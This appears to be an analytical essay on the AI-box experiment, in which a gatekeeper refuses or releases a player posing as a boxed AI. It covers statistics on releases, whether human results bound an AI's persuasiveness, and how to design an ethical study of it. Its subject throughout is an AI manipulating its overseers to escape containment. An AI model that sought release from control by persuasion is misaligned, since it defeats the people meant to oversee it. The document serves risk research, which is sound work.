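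The release is also evidence about the gatekeeper. With these figures, a reader who began by thinking the gatekeeper was equally likely to be indifferent or motivated should put the chance of indifference at 76% after the release. The release is therefore a reason to suspect that the gatekeeper never cared much about the outcome, though it doesn't prove it.

Doubts about the players' honesty weaken the strongest evidence most. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the players agreed on a release beforehand. A release by a motivated gatekeeper then favours the strong hypothesis by 5.4 to 1, down from 10 to 1. For an indifferent gatekeeper, the ratio barely changes, falling from 1.5 to 1.4.

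Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and changing some of them changes the answer substantially. If a weak persuader could persuade 20% of motivated gatekeepers instead of 5%, a release by one of them would favour the strong hypothesis by only 2.5 to 1. So two people can agree about everything that happened in a game and still reasonably disagree about how strong the evidence is.

### What twenty refusals leave open

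Suppose 20 comparable gatekeepers play and all of them refuse. The observed release rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. Doctors have the same difficulty when a new treatment has harmed none of its first few patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for such cases. If the true rate is u, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for u gives

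u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 refusals, u is 13.9%. A release rate of 13.9% would produce 20 straight refusals one time in 20, and any higher rate would produce them less often. At a 13.9% rate, the next 20 gatekeepers would have a 95% chance of including at least one who released the AI.

| Refusals in a row, with no releases | 95% upper limit on the release rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
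| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

3/n is a good approximation for more than 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might think that a complication they had never seen would never happen.

The true rate is probably lower than the upper limit. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a better single estimate, which is 2% for 20 refusals. They developed it for comparing medical procedures, where always assuming the worst can hide a real improvement. A company deciding whether to trust a guard with a dangerous AI has more reason to use the upper limit, because one release could be a disaster.

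Twenty refusals are still strong evidence against some hypotheses. In the invented example, a strong persuader with a 50% chance of winning over each motivated gatekeeper would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing 20 times in a row. A weak persuader with a 5% chance each time would have a 36% chance of doing so. The refusals would therefore almost rule out the strong persuader, but they could not distinguish a 5% release rate from a rate of nearly zero.

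The formula also assumes independent trials. Gatekeepers who took the same course may share a weakness, so their refusals provide less evidence than the same number from a more varied group. The AI player may also improve between the first game and the twentieth. The limit applies only to the AI player who took part, so twenty refusals against a poor persuader put no limit on how often the same gatekeepers would release the AI when playing against a good one.

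### From a human player to a more capable AI

Most people who follow these experiments want to learn about AI. The usual argument is that a human player's success sets a lower bound on an AI's. If a person can get out of the box by typing, an AI that is better at persuasion should get out at least as often. Babcock and colleagues used this reasoning in 2016 to argue against two-way conversations.

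The argument is sound if the AI faces the same gatekeepers, with the same stakes, through the same channel, because it could then send whatever messages the human player would have sent, or better ones if it found them. The human's success rate is then a lower bound on the AI's, but that bound changes if the conditions do. Suppose a human player gets out in half of all games against volunteers with $20 at stake, but would get out in only 5% of games against trained guards with careers to lose. An equally persuasive AI should succeed against at least 5% of those guards, but the volunteers' games give no reason to expect 50%.

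Real guards may well be harder to persuade than volunteers, because a company can choose and train them, and they could study transcripts of earlier tests. When the players are friends, a human's success in the game also can't be assumed to set a lower bound on how persuasive an unfamiliar AI would be. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were all strangers to the people they spoke to, and that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

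The difference in stakes affects the argument in both directions. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, an AI player who announces a cure for cancer has produced one within the story. A real AI would have to supply a cure or fake one convincingly. The human player therefore has a power the machine lacks, and a release that depended on it would not set a lower bound. But the human player can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, while a capable AI might have a great deal to offer.

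The channel may matter more than people expected in 2002. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for an AI held to human speed and length. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

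A company might therefore remove much of this advantage by slowing its AI down to a human pace. The human players' results would still be relevant, since people win some games at that pace, but the company would have less reason to assume that the AI would do better than the human players. However, the experiments tested the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 in short conversations about policy. A future system might be more persuasive even with few words.

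At some point a channel becomes too narrow for intelligence to help. In one proposed version of the game, the gatekeeper plans to begin by typing that the AI is destroyed, so the AI player can prepare only one message. A commenter calculated that the chat software would limit that message to about the length of four tweets, and suspected that even a superintelligence couldn't make much use of its abilities in so little text. Yudkowsky thought he would have a decent chance of winning. Nobody seems to have played this version for stakes high enough to interest him.

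An AI also needs the other person's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used an assistant that quietly argued for or against a universal basic income, opposing whatever view they held. This had little effect on their views. The assistant relied on people's own conversations for a chance to raise the subject. A gatekeeper has to discuss the AI's release for hours, which gives the AI a much better opportunity, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that persuades people in one setting will do so in another.

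### The 2015 dispute

LessWrong users argued about what the AI-box experiment tests after the organiser of one of the site's reading groups published *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* in 2015. The organiser thought the site's users drew firm conclusions from thought experiments without checking them against evidence. In the comments, the organiser called the experiment a game whose rules favoured the AI, and asked what it tested besides two people's ability to outwit each other.

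A defender of the experiments called a release an existence proof. If human social skill is sometimes enough to persuade a gatekeeper, nobody can dismiss the danger from superhuman skill by saying, as some people do, that no amount of social skill would let an AI talk its way out.

A critic answered that this follows only if the game is enough like a real guard's situation. The defender thought this objection changed the subject, because the experiment was a reply to one particular claim, and anyone with a different reason for trusting boxes could raise it separately. The critic then imagined an experiment in which a coin flip decides whether the AI gets out. People could object to that design without having an opinion on whether boxes work.

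As the coin-flip example shows, a release is an existence proof only if persuasion caused it. The defender assumes that it did, but outsiders who can't read the conversation have to trust the players about that. The critic, however, demanded more realism than the disputed claim requires, because someone who says that no words could move them is making a claim about games as well as real boxes.

The critic also objected that because gatekeepers must stay and engage, an AI player can win by exhausting them or giving them arguments too long to check. This objection is fair if real guards can end the conversation at any time, but a guard whose employer requires long conversations with the AI would be in much the same position as the gatekeeper.

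Another commenter accused the organiser of praising evidence while throwing away some of the only data available. The commenter agreed that the data were weak but argued that a proper test was impossible without a superintelligence. That was a good defence in 2015, but it is less convincing now that an experimenter can have a real AI system play the AI. The lower-bound argument is still necessary for systems more capable than any researchers have tested.

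### A study that could separate the causes

The published games are too few to separate the effects of motive and confidence. A better study would vary both outside stakes and prior confidence.

An experimenter can assign stakes at random but can't assign confidence the same way. The experimenter would first ask all the volunteers how sure they were that they would refuse, and divide them into a confident group and a doubtful one. Half of each group, chosen at random, would then play for high stakes and half for low. Any difference in results between the high-stakes and low-stakes games would be an effect of the stakes. A difference between confident and doubtful gatekeepers would be harder to interpret, because confident people might also know more about AI or be more stubborn. To test confidence itself, the experimenter could try to reduce it in a random half of the confident volunteers,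 perhaps with a procedure like the one Sagarin and colleagues used to dispel people's belief that they were immune to deceptive appeals.

Before playing, gatekeepers would record why they wanted the AI kept in the box, how much the money mattered to them, and whether they thought a superhuman AI could persuade them. This record would replace Finney's public interview.

Every gatekeeper should face the same AI system, with the same instructions and the same limits on speed and length, because human players tire, improve with practice and are not always available. In the final experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who found no human partner within three minutes got an AI partner instead, and they made up 66 of the 141 people in the AI group. They may have differed from the people who found a human partner, for example in the time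 of day they took part.

The experimenter should publicly register the plan, including the rules for excluding sessions from the analysis, and list every session before it starts. Exclusions can remove much of the data. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to persuade others to choose a particular policy. The researchers kept 184 of 413 trials. They dropped 47 unfinished games and another 182 in which the person being persuaded had not started from the choice the design required. An experimenter who excluded that many gatekeepers after seeing their decisions could produce almost any release rate.

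Independent readers would then check the transcripts. If the experimenter removed the endings, the readers could judge how seriously each gatekeeper had resisted without knowing the result. They would have to promise confidentiality. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest, because the conversations often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

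The number of gatekeepers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the release rate is 60% with low stakes and 30% with high stakes. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42.

The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The whole study would need 84 gatekeepers, 21 for each combination of stakes and confidence.

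That is enough to show whether stakes matter on average. Testing for an interaction, meaning whether stakes matter more for doubtful gatekeepers than for confident ones, usually takes far more people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average effect, and that the interaction is often half as large. The ratio of effect to error is then a quarter of what it was, and restoring it takes four squared, or 16, times as many people.

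In each row below, high stakes reduce the release rate by 30 percentage points on average. The totals are approximate.

| Reduction in one confidence group | Reduction in the other | Gatekeepers needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | None | 84 |
| 45 points | 15 points | 336 |
| 37.5 points | 22.5 points | 1,344 |

Researchers sometimes avoid these numbers by finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and concluding that the groups differ. This inference is faulty because an effect that just reaches significance among doubtful gatekeepers and just misses it among confident ones may be nearly the same size in both. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this error among the reasons that so many small studies appear to find interactions.

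Money is another obstacle. Suppose gatekeepers with high stakes receive £500 and keep it if they refuse. If 70% of them refuse, a study of 84 people would pay out about £14,700 and one of 1,344 people about £235,000, in addition to wages. A researcher would probably do better to measure the effect of stakes well and leave the interaction for later.

### Consent and distress

A study like this would expose people to hours of deliberate manipulation. Yudkowsky's protocol treats the AI player as "freed from all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument". It allows the AI player to concede if a real emergency requires the two players to trust each other, but gives the gatekeeper no way to leave early. Two enthusiasts can agree to these terms, but researchers normally have to let participants leave whenever they want.

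The right to leave conflicts with the use of high stakes. If gatekeepers lose £500 by leaving, someone in distress has a strong reason to stay, but if they keep it, anyone can secure the money by leaving after a minute. Researchers could pay gatekeepers who leave early in proportion to the time they completed, and record leaving as a separate result. They could then report the release rate twice, counting early departures first as releases and then as refusals.

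Consent is simpler in one respect than in most research on manipulation, because gatekeepers already know that the AI's goal is to get out. Wachowiak and colleagues, by contrast, obtained informed consent without revealing the AI's goals, and let participants withdraw their data afterwards. Researchers could use a consent form to tell gatekeepers that the AI will try to manipulate them, for how long, and that some people have found such games upsetting or exhausting. They couldn't tell gatekeepers exactly what the AI would write, so gatekeepers would be consenting to something they could only partly foresee.

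Gatekeepers who are confident of winning may still be anxious when they play. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch thought the logic of the game made losing impossible, but sat down to play with jittery hands and couldn't concentrate on anything else. Researchers could exclude people for whom the experience might be dangerous, and have an observer who can stop the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues used a second AI to warn participants, and a similar one could alert the observer instead. Using an AI as the persuader would also spare human players the kind of experience that led Yudkowsky to stop.

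Researchers could also limit what the AI may do, for example by forbidding threats against real people and the use of private information. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used hypothetical financial and emotional problems with prewritten questions, so participants did not have to reveal their own troubles. A real AI would not have to respect such limits, so refusals in a restricted test are even weaker evidence of safety, while a release shows that the AI could succeed without the forbidden methods.

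The order of the questions asked afterwards also matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers asked participants what they thought the AI had been trying to achieve, then revealed its hidden incentive. Participants judged its advice again and said whether the incentive was morally wrong before they received a full explanation. Gatekeepers could similarly explain their decision and say what they thought the study was testing before anyone told them. Researchers should contact them again about a week later to check for lasting distress and to ask those who released the AI whether they still stand by the decision, since SoundLogic's answer changed once he had time to think.
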